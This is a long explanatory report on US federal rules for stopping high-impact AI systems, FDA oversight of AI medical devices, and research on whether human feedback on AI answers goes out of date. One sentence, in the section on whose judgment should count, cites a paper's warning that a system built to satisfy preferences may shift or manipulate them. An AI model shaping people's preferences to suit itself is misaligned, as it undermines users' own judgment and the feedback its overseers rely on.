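An agency can lawfully keep using a high-impact system without following all seven practices if its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer must conclude in writing, from a risk assessment of that system, that following a practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with the reasons.

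The chief AI officer must certify every year that a waiver is still valid, and must reassess it if the system's conditions or context change significantly. OMB sets no such yearly deadline for the monitoring itself, whereas New York City's law on hiring tools requires a bias audit from within the past year.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. Agencies must still let people opt in or out where possible, and apply the practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense because a small trial can be the best way to find out how a system performs. But OMB sets no maximum size or length, so it would be hard to prove that an agency was wrong to call a tool a pilot for years.

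### How many systems does the rule cover?

The official inventory for 2025, which omits the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, lists 3,611 AI uses. Agencies classed 445 of them, or about 12%, as high-impact. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) attributes 215 of the high-impact uses to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Agencies had presumed another 110 uses were high-impact but then decided they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

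Far fewer than 445 systems had to comply by the deadline, because that total includes pilots, retired systems and systems not yet in use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) likewise required answers about risk management only for fully deployed high-impact uses. Agencies had to say, in one multiple-choice answer, whether they had a process for ongoing monitoring. They did not have to report what the monitoring had found, so an outsider could not use the answers to tell a good system from a bad one.

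*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's data, counts 40 high-impact uses with monitoring established, 87 with monitoring in progress and 318 with no answer. Many of the blanks probably belong to uses that were exempt from the question, although the register presents them as silence about safeguards. The 87 are more worrying because, after the deadline, "in progress" was not a valid reason to keep a fully deployed system running without a waiver. Some of these answers may have been out of date, though, because several agencies changed their own inventories around the deadline.

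### What happened at the deadline

The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply by 3 April 2026. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a mixture of compliance, relabelling and silence.

The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every AI use that fell short of federal standards, which is the clearest sign that the rule had stopped something. The report does not identify any of those uses. The department's new inventory listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

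Veterans Affairs also said it had complied, and it answered the risk management questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage, which exempted them from the practices. NASA said it had removed uses that did not meet the requirements and that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards. But in its own inventory, NASA listed the monitoring protocols for that use as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete.

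The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, although its inventory listed one high-impact pilot as retired. It gave no information about an appeal process for its other two high-impact uses. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to end any use, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk, so this claim was hard to check.

Other agencies decided that some systems were no longer high-impact, which removed the duty to monitor them just as switching them off would have. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with an AI records system, while its one deployed high-impact use still did not meet every requirement. The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Some of these decisions may well have been right, since a general office assistant is unlikely to be the basis for a decision about anyone's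 rights.

Agencies hardly used waivers, the official exception. FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had waived independent review of the tool, although it didn't need a waiver because it had classed the tool as not high-impact. Agencies may have found it easier to reclassify a system than to justify a waiver every year.

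The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security did not answer FedScoop or publish updated inventories at the time. Homeland Security had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, including Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph people and match their faces against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

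Homeland Security filled in most of the missing answers in its July update. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also describes several unexplained changes. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status, although the department listed it as operational since September 2025, and deleted the tool's risk management answers, all of which had read "in progress". Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was not high-impact and deleted the answers it had already given.

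ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. An AI tool for screening CVs was retired after only a few months. A stop rule should end the use of high-impact systems like these if they fall short, but FedScoop reported no official reason for either retirement. A system can be retired because it failed, because staff no longer needed it or because it attracted bad publicity.

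*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

Given the statements from Labor and NASA, agencies probably stopped some systems because of the rule. But none of FedScoop's reports names a system that an agency said it had switched off because monitoring was missing or had produced bad results.

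### What the watchdogs found

In September 2026, two inspectors general, who audit agencies from within government, published findings on how the tax and small-business agencies had applied the rules.

The first looked at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Staff there said they had checked the data behind their AI systems, but four of the five cases examined had no documents describing any testing. Managers told the inspector general that they had not prioritized documentation or standard procedures. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the agency promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. M-25-21 requires those assessments before deployment, so any deployed use without an assessment or a waiver should have been out of service by April.

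Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and missing documents do not prove that nobody did the tests. But without those documents, someone who later has to decide whether the system has got worse would have no record to compare it with. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had already found in March 2026 that the IRS inventory omitted several AI tools intended to help build criminal cases, and a stop rule has little effect on a system that is missing from the agency's inventory.

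At the Small Business Administration (SBA), the inspector general found no process for identifying high-impact uses and an AI governance board that had never met. In April, the SBA was among the agencies that reported no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the inventory. The inspector general considered it high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. M-25-21 presumes that detecting fraudulent use of government services is high-impact, so the managers at least needed to explain their decision in writing. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

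### A stop rule that agencies apply to themselves

The same agency decides whether its system is high-impact, designs the monitoring, judges the results, grants any waiver and orders the shutdown. It also loses the benefit of the system when the system stops. This can weaken the rule even if everyone acts honestly, because an official who finds a system useful has an incentive to decide a borderline classification in the way that keeps it running.

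Guidance can push more of these decisions in the same direction. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the supporting data and logic supplies a separate justification for the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. He welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that summaries and recommendations about a candidate will probably affect who gets the job. He also noted that calling a tool high-impact does not ban it.

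The argument for the exemption is sound if the official repeats the important parts of the assessment. But careful review takes time, and agencies have been losing staff. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture who said the government no longer had the resources for constant human involvement. He wanted agents with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring instead. If other agencies are as short of staff, some will claim the exemption for reviews that are too quick to justify it.

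Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thought asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process would be much easier. Her test would cover more systems, including some trivial ones, but would leave agencies less room to argue that a system isn't covered.

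Even so, the rule's deadline prompted several agencies to publish details they had previously left out, and the public inventories let journalists notice when labels changed. An inspector general could compare the SBA's fraud pilot with a written definition. OMB could make this outside scrutiny more effective by requiring agencies to publish a reason for every downgrade, retirement and return to pilot status, and by having someone outside the agency check a sample of them.

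### Medical devices

An outside regulator makes more of these decisions for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises devices for sale, including AI software that reads scans or looks for signs of disease. Some systems fall under both sets of rules. Veterans Affairs' high-impact uses include AI that helps review colonoscopy results. The department must monitor the tool as its user, and the FDA may also regulate its manufacturer. A private hospital using the same tool would have no duties under M-25-21.

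The FDA's strongest condition for keeping a device on the market applies to devices that need premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk products. The approval order can require the manufacturer to run a further study or submit regular reports after the device goes on sale. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the FDA may withdraw the approval under US device regulations (21 CFR 814.46). The FDA must first offer the manufacturer a hearing, but it does not have to show that the device has harmed anyone. It may also withdraw approval if new information shows that the device is unsafe or ineffective.

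Most AI devices take an easier route called 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance does not normally require a study afterwards, but the FDA can order one under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if, for example, the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. These orders usually cover up to three years of surveillance. A manufacturer that ignores an order can no longer legally sell the device, but it has no duty to do the surveillance unless the FDA issues one.

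Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. This reporting works best when people can see that something has gone wrong. If a hospital's new scanner causes an AI tool to gradually miss more tumours, each missed tumour may look like an ordinary difficult case.

Planned follow-up of AI medical devices appears to be uncommon. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined FDA documents for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 and found a prospective post-market study in only 9% of them. Manufacturers may have monitored other devices without mentioning it in these documents, so the figure is a better measure of public reporting than of actual monitoring.

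The FDA has moved towards closer monitoring, mostly through advice. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, which encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance in use. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure that performance, including how to detect a decline and what should trigger a response. It stressed that the request set no new regulatory expectations.

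The FDA's rules on planned changes are firmer. Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan includes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

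For example, the manufacturer of a scan-reading tool might plan to retrain it every year on images from new hospitals, and promise that each version will find at least 92% of tumours in a specified test set. If a new version finds 89%, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The benefits agency could use the same approach when it switches language models. Its plan might be specific enough if it named the type of change, the test and the pass mark, but a general intention to use newer models would not be.

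A change plan controls only the next version, though. If the test set stays the same while patients and scanners change, a new version can pass the test and still perform badly in hospitals. The existing version also stays in use when its replacement fails the test, even if the existing version's accuracy has fallen since the FDA authorised it.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Evidence | Freshness | Limit | Decision-maker | Consequence |
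|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, high-impact federal AI | Seven practices, including monitoring and feedback | Periodic, and after significant modifications; yearly for waivers | All practices in place; no performance figure | The agency itself | Agency must stop using the function |
| FDA premarket approval | Studies or reports named in the approval order | Timetable in the order | Requirements met; device still safe and effective | FDA | FDA may withdraw approval |
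| FDA section 522 order | Surveillance study | Usually up to three years | Compliance with the order | FDA | Manufacturer can no longer legally sell the device |
| FDA change control plan | Tests described in the plan | Before each planned change | Pass marks in the plan | Manufacturer, within the authorised plan | New version cannot go out under the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Performance data | Throughout the system's life; no fixed interval | Compliance with the Act; acceptable risk | Provider first, then the national authority | Correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall |

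## Do people judge the same AI output differently over time?

People change their judgments of the same thing, sometimes within days. The best evidence comes from two studies. In one, people faced the same choices several times over two weeks and often decided differently when the choice was hard. The other analysed more than a million votes on AI models that had not changed, and found that voters became steadily more likely to reject both answers they saw. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January.

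Under a rule that ended a service when approval fell below a fixed level, any of these changes would count as evidence about the system, even though some are evidence about the people judging it.

### Asking the same people again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The task has the same form as preference data, a choice between two options, though participants did not judge an AI system's output. The study had 1,410 participants, but the results cover only the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Of those, 132 completed all five. Sessions took about 22 minutes and were usually two days apart.

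Participants saw 60 pairs of patients in each session. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

The six repeated pairs varied in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. In one of the hard pairs, the first patient had waited nine years, had no violent convictions, had two children to support and would gain 10 years of life. The second had waited seven years and had two violent convictions, but had four children to support and would gain 15 years of life.

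The researchers measured response stability, which is how often a person made their own more frequent choice:

response stability = times the person made their usual choice / times they saw the pair

Someone who saw a pair eight times and picked the same patient six times would score 75%. On average, between 6% and 20% of answers went against the person's usual choice, and this happened more often on harder pairs.

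Someone who chose by coin toss would still have a "usual" choice by luck, and over six to ten tosses, only about 34% to 38% of their answers would go against it. Participants' 20% rate on the least stable pair was therefore more than half the rate expected from guessing.

The difficulty of the choice explains much of this. Keswani and colleagues used each person's other answers to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then calculated how close the two patients' total scores were. People changed their answers more when the scores were close. They also changed their answers more if they took many features into account, and slightly more if they took longer to answer, so haste is unlikely to be the main cause.

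*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller kidney study by some of the same researchers, found the same pattern. Participants answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of the two experiments, with 52 people, at most 1% of answers changed on pairs where almost everyone agreed, compared with 12% to 14% on controversial pairs. People also took longer when they went against their usual choice, typically eight seconds instead of six.

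Neither result shows that people's moral views changed. The main measure in the 2025 study combines repeats within a session with repeats days apart, and someone who contradicts themselves within 22 minutes probably hasn't changed their view of who should get a kidney. The 6% to 20% range is better evidence of how unreliable a single answer is than of how quickly answers go out of date.

### Did people change how they decide?

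The second measure, model stability, comes closer to that question. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from one session, and another to their answers from the next. They then had both models predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients, and compared the predictions:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

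A model stability score of 1 means complete agreement between two models, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance. If the models agreed on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the score would be 0.6.

One person's models agreed less when they came from sessions further apart. The correlation was statistically significant but weak (−0.12), so the time between sessions explains very little of the difference between the models.

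Some disagreement is also unavoidable, because 60 answers are too few to pin down how someone decides. Boerstler and colleagues checked this by simulating participants who always followed a fixed rule. Models fitted to these participants' separate sessions agreed on only about 89% of pairs. For real people in the same experiment, the figure was about 80%, which suggests that something about their decisions varied from one session to the next. Models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, but these models drew on all of each person's sessions and so had less random error. The gap between 80% and 73% therefore understates how much more people resemble their past selves than they resemble strangers.

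Keswani and colleagues then tested how this instability affects an AI system trained on the answers. They split participants at the median on both measures and compared the 153 people who were unstable on both with the 147 who were stable on both. When a neural network was trained on one person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Much of this difference is expected, because no model can reliably predict someone who gives different answers to the same question.

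The trend over time is more informative, because noise alone would make predictions bad from the start but wouldn't make them worse over time. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on all the later ones. For the unstable group, when the model was trained on session one, three or four, its errors increased with the number of questions since training. When it was trained on session two, the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The increases were smaller for everyone else.

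This is the study's best evidence that preference data can become stale within two weeks. However, some participants may instead have become more careless with each session, which would make their later answers harder to predict however recent the training data was. The researchers could have checked this by comparing how often people contradicted themselves within early sessions and within late ones.

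### The same test with AI answers

Choices about AI answers can be just as unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared two chatbot answers to a question of their own, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. In the rest, they either switched to the other answer or no longer had a preference.

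When people first called an answer "much better", they stuck with it 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". That fits the kidney results, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The researchers still acted on it, using only the "much better" pairs to test their reward model.

Three days is a short time for tastes to change, so most of these switches were probably noise. They still matter for the benefits assistant, because if its developer asked 100 claimants which of two explanations was slightly better, and asked again the following week, about 40 might answer differently. A developer who had collected only the second set of answers could easily mistake it for a change in what claimants want.

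### A million votes on unchanged models

To find out whether judgments move in one direction, researchers need many judgments of something that stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, took these judgments from the records of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and then votes for one, calls it a tie or chooses "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

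Many models on the site were fixed versions, because the developer had either published the weights or sold a dated version that it promised not to change. Chen and colleagues analysed the 1,260,967 votes on pairs of such models between May 2023 and August 2024.

They describe each vote with a simple threshold model. The voter perceives some quality in each answer, q(A) and q(B), and has a minimum standard, r, that an answer must reach to be acceptable:

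- if the better of q(A) and q(B) is below r, the voter chooses "both are bad"
- otherwise, the voter prefers the answer with the higher quality

Suppose two explanations of housing support deserve 62 and 55 out of 100. A voter who requires at least 60 would choose the first, while a voter who requires at least 65 would reject both, even though they agree about which explanation is better.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The overall share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

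Over the same period, the site's models improved enough that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all models was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Voters' standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved. This makes it more plausible that higher expectations held down approval of GOV.UK Chat as its answers improved.

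### Testing other explanations

"Both are bad" votes could have risen even if people had not become harder to please. People might have asked harder questions, or the site might have attracted more critical visitors. The companies might also have changed how they ran models that were supposed to stay the same. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on votes where each of these explanations should matter less.

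| Possible explanation | Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Harder questions | All votes, adjusted for language, subject, difficulty and length of conversation | 1.57 |
| Harder questions | Easy single questions in English | 1.30 |
| Hidden changes to the models | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
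| Hidden changes to the models | Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Votes between one redesign and the next | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Different voters | The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Different voters | The same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |

The rise was statistically significant in every row. The last two rows matter most because they show the same voters becoming harsher. Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because the raters change, as enthusiasts buy first and more critical customers follow.

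Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. Among voters' first recorded votes, the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each month later that people arrived. These voters had no earlier votes on the site to learn from, so they may have brought higher standards from using AI elsewhere. They may also have been different kinds of people, and such a change in who votes is another way for feedback to become outdated.

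Using one very good model did not make people harsher on their next vote. If better AI does raise people's standards, it probably does so gradually, through many experiences. Psychologists have long held that people judge each new thing against a reference point built up from everything similar they have encountered.

### What the votes cannot rule out

The public records include labels such as language and difficulty, but not the questions or answers, so people could have asked harder questions in ways that the labels don't show. Chen and colleagues estimated how large this hidden effect would have to be to cancel out the trend. On their standard assumption, it would have to be 36 times as strong as the effect of everything they could measure. On their most cautious assumption, it would have to be only 2.7 times as strong, which is large but not impossible. A check on questions that many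 people had asked gave a similar rise of 1.61 points, but from too few votes to be statistically significant.

The data identifies each "voter" by internet address. Several people in one office may share an address, and one person may use several. This makes comparisons of voters with themselves less reliable, though it seems unlikely to create a steady rise on its own.

The votes also cannot show whether people raised their standards or got better at spotting mistakes, because raising r has the same effect in the threshold model as lowering q(A) and q(B). The difference would matter for the benefits assistant. If claimants had learned to notice when an answer left out an exception, their new ratings would be more accurate than the old ones, whereas if they had only become used to better chatbots, both sets of ratings would be equally accurate but reflect different standards.

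The votes also don't prove that better AI caused the change. The average quality of the models on the site rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months, such as public distrust of AI companies, would fit the data equally well. The voters were volunteers who enjoy comparing chatbots, and their standards may have risen faster than those of most benefit claimants. The data ends in August 2024, so it can't show whether standards have kept up with the large improvements in models since then.

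### Do relative judgments last longer?

The share of ties did not change, so the extra "both are bad" votes came from people who would otherwise have picked a winner. Among votes that did pick a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend from January to August 2024. Allowing for statistical error, that share could have changed by at most about 2 points over the period, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14.

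This supports a distinction between absolute and relative judgments. People need a standard to judge whether an answer is acceptable, and that standard can change, but they can judge which of two answers is better by comparing them directly. A similar difference appears between people judging at the same time. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares two ways of collecting aesthetic judgments. Judges' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, while their rankings were somewhat closer to one another when they compared pairs instead.

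The relative judgments on Chatbot Arena were less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models, and then levelled off, so the flat period is less than eight months long. The share is also averaged over many pairs, which could hide opposite changes in individual pairs.

The kidney study's participants made relative judgments and still changed their answers. That can be consistent with this finding, because Keswani and colleagues tracked individual choices, while Chen and colleagues tracked the overall result. Suppose 67 out of 100 people prefer the stronger model's answer. A month later, 12 of them switch to the weaker one, and 12 of the other 33 switch to the stronger one. Although 24 people have changed their minds, the result is still 67 to 33.

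A group's relative judgments can therefore stay reliable even when those of individuals are not. Old comparisons may still be a fair guide to which of two unchanged explanations most claimants prefer, at least for a few months, but they are a poor guide to what one particular claimant would choose today. They also cannot show which option a group prefers when the split is close. In one of the pairs tested by Boerstler and colleagues, 52.9% of all choices went to the first patient, while people went against their own usual choice about 14% of the time. A majority that small might disappear if people were asked again.

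Relative judgments have another limit. A general rise in standards would not affect a reward model trained only on comparisons, but a developer who collected nothing else would have no way of noticing that claimants had started to find both answers unacceptable. Almost all the models that Chen and colleagues checked showed the same drift, so ratings of unchanged models might help to correct for it.

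### Moral change or noise

Suppose a claimant compares a short and a long explanation of a benefit decision in January and prefers the short one. In March she compares the same two and prefers the long one. She may have had no real preference and picked at random both times. She may have been tired in January and wanted less to read. Perhaps she has since had to repay money because of an exception the short version left out. Or she may have come to care more about understanding decisions than about getting through them quickly.

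All four reasons would look identical in the preference data. The first two have little bearing on what the assistant should do. The third is a reason to change the assistant, since she has learned something relevant. The fourth is a change in her values, and it is harder to decide whether the assistant should follow it.

Keswani and colleagues found that many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. These participants may have been saving effort, in which case their early answers were more careful. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers were better. The researchers could not tell from the choices alone which explanation was right, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

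Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tried to sort changed ratings by type. In PRISM, a public set of ratings, they found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same AI answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as "non-attitudes", where the person probably had no opinion to report. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

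Another 14 cases seemed to be preferences that people made up on the spot. In one, a rater gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like misunderstandings of the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers inferred these reasons from the content, without asking the raters. They also selected only large disagreements, so the proportions do not apply to preference data in general.

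Better surveys could separate some of these causes. Repeating a few questions within the hour would show how often people contradict themselves when nothing has changed. If they change their answers more often after six months, the difference roughly measures real change. The direction of the changes also helps, because random switches tend to cancel out across a large group. This makes the steady rise on Chatbot Arena hard to explain as noise, although it could still reflect a change in something other than people's values.

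Throwing out inconsistent answers can introduce bias. In a second set of ratings, of how harmful requests to an AI system were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the difference in scores may arise because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer who removed those raters to clean up the data would end up with a stricter system, and might not realise that this was a choice about values.

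### Whose judgment should count?

When someone's view really has changed, the obvious choice is to follow the latest one. The person has to live with the system now, and has usually learned something since the first judgment. Following old preferences can also be disrespectful, because it treats people as if they had no right to change their minds. For a public service, there is also a democratic argument that today's claimants should not have to accept what a pilot group wanted two years ago.

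But the latest judgment isn't always the best one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that preferences can shift simply because time passes, as when people put off a task they had planned to do. A claimant might ask the assistant in January to remind her every month to report her income, but be dismissing every reminder by March. Her earlier request still deserves some weight, because ignoring it could leave her in debt. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) connects this problem to economists' research on self-control and addiction, and notes that an AI assistant, unlike a person, can commit to carrying out a plan.

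Always following current preferences carries a further danger. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that a system designed to satisfy them may end up shifting or manipulating them, for example by teaching people to like what it already does well. A judgment made before the person used the system avoids that influence, but it also leaves out everything the person has learned from using it.

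Sometimes neither judgment should decide the matter. Someone who switches between two kidney patients may think the patients' claims are equal, as Boerstler and colleagues suggest. That view is consistent, and a system that copied either answer would mistake it for a preference. The outcome still matters to the patients, so an openly stated rule for close cases, such as choosing the patient who has waited longer or drawing lots, would be fairer to them than letting the result depend on which day someone answered a survey.

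One possible compromise is to combine a person's judgments from different times, which requires deciding how much weight to give each. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes this difficulty and a deeper objection from philosophers, that a person is more than a series of separate moments whose wishes can be added together. For example, a promise is supposed to bind the person who made it even after their mood has changed.

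Another approach is to ask what the person would want with full information, enough time and no pressure. This would rule out an answer given when tired and keep one based on experience. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) objects that the choice of ideal conditions is itself a preference. One person may trust the decisions she makes calmly and alone, while another trusts the ones she makes after talking to her family. The paper concludes that any answer has to include people's preferences about their own preferences. The developer could ask claimants which of their two judgments they stand by and why, though this would work better for a small sample than for millions of users.

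For the benefits assistant, the best answer probably depends on what people are judging. The law determines whether someone qualifies for housing support, so a change in claimants' opinions should not alter that answer. Current claimants should usually decide the tone and length of explanations, provided there are enough of them to rule out noise.

Judgments about whether the assistant is good enough are the hardest to deal with because they are the most likely to drift. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting two figures, one measured against a fixed standard and one showing how satisfied people are now. If the first stays level while the second falls, the assistant is performing as well as before but people expect more from it. That is a good reason to improve it, but a reason to switch it off only if claimants have something better to use instead, and a helpline with a two-hour wait might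 not be better.

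## How do new users, tasks and models make old feedback outdated?

Feedback can go out of date even if everyone who gave it still holds the same opinion. Different people may start using the system, or the same people may ask it different things. The public may come to expect AI to behave differently, or the developer may replace the model. The evidence is strongest for new models and weakest for changes in public expectations.

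### New users

A system's users can change a great deal in under two years. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that English fell from over 80% of the prompts on Chatbot Arena in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. Elsewhere the paper gives a somewhat smaller shift, with non-English prompts rising from 23.9% to 43.5%. Russian grew steadily, from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese jumped to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025.

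The language of a request is only a rough guide to who wrote it, since one person may write in two languages. A new mix of users makes old feedback outdated only if the groups judge answers differently.

Suppose the benefits assistant can explain a decision briefly or at length. Among experienced claimants, 65% prefer the short explanation. Among first-time claimants, who don't know the terms, only 25% do. At launch, 80% of users are experienced, so the overall share who prefer the short explanation is

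0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 25% = 57%

A year later, after a wave of redundancies, half of the users are first-time claimants:

0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 25% = 45%

Most users now prefer the long explanation, although no claimant has changed their mind. The majority preference switches from the short explanation to the long one once experienced claimants fall below 62.5% of users. If both groups had preferred the short explanation, no change in the mix of users could have reversed the result.

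A developer that had recorded which group each person belonged to would see that the old judgments were still accurate for each group. It would also see that neither explanation suits everyone, and could offer each group the one its members prefer. If it looked only at the overall figure, it might conclude that tastes had changed.

Meta ran into this problem with its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the models behind them. The reward model favoured English answers even when the user had written in Hindi, so Meta collected extra comparisons and added training examples based on the failures. On a hard test set, the share of answers with an unrequested English translation fell from 64.4% to 1.1%.

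### New tasks

The questions on Chatbot Arena also became more complex. Mathematics, coding and multi-turn conversations made up a growing share of them, according to Singh, Nan and colleagues.

The questions changed less from one month to the next. The researchers examined 197,217 single-question conversations that the site had sent to models from Cohere, where many of the researchers work. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-identical wording. The researchers conclude that one month's prompts often resemble the next month's. The overlap alone only modestly supports this, since more than 90% of December's prompts did not reappear, but people can ask about the same subject in different words.

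The researchers also fine-tuned three copies of a small model, with data from the site making up none, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On a test built from the site's questions and judged by another AI model, the copies beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Their scores on a general knowledge test did not improve. Knowing what people ask on a site helps a developer do well there, but the experiment did not measure how quickly that advantage fades.

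For the benefits assistant, last month's feedback is therefore probably a fair guide to this month's questions, while feedback from two years ago may not be. Fully refreshing the feedback every month would mostly add judgments on familiar kinds of question. The agency could instead count the topics each month, which requires no human judgments, and start a new round of feedback when the mix has shifted by, say, 10 percentage points. A jump like the one in Chinese prompts would then trigger a new round within weeks rather than at the next annual review.

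The agency should also score new questions separately from repeated ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge which of two answers was better. They tested these judges on fresh answers to competition maths questions, some of which had appeared in the training data. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges did worse on questions that were not in the training data, by up to 10 points. The judges may have partly memorised the solutions to the questions they had already seen. An agency that kept reusing the same test questions could likewise overestimate how well its checks work on claimants' new questions.

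Old results can also mislead an operator about which version of a system to go back to. Singh, Nan and colleagues simulated contests between four models on two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but 20% on the second. The contests started mostly with the first type and shifted towards the second. Removing D halfway through changed the final ranking of the four models, because D's record came almost entirely from the earlier tasks.

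The researchers invented the win rates, so the simulation shows only that this can happen. But if the benefits agency planned to return to last year's version after a breach, it would first need to test that version on this year's questions.

### Changing norms

A norm is a shared standard for what an AI system ought to do, which can differ from what a particular user would like. For the benefits assistant, norms might cover whether to tell a claimant that an appeal looks hopeless and how readily to hand someone over to a human adviser.

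Voters on Chatbot Arena grew more likely to reject both answers. This shows that voters on that one website came to expect better answers, but not that they changed their views of how AI should behave.

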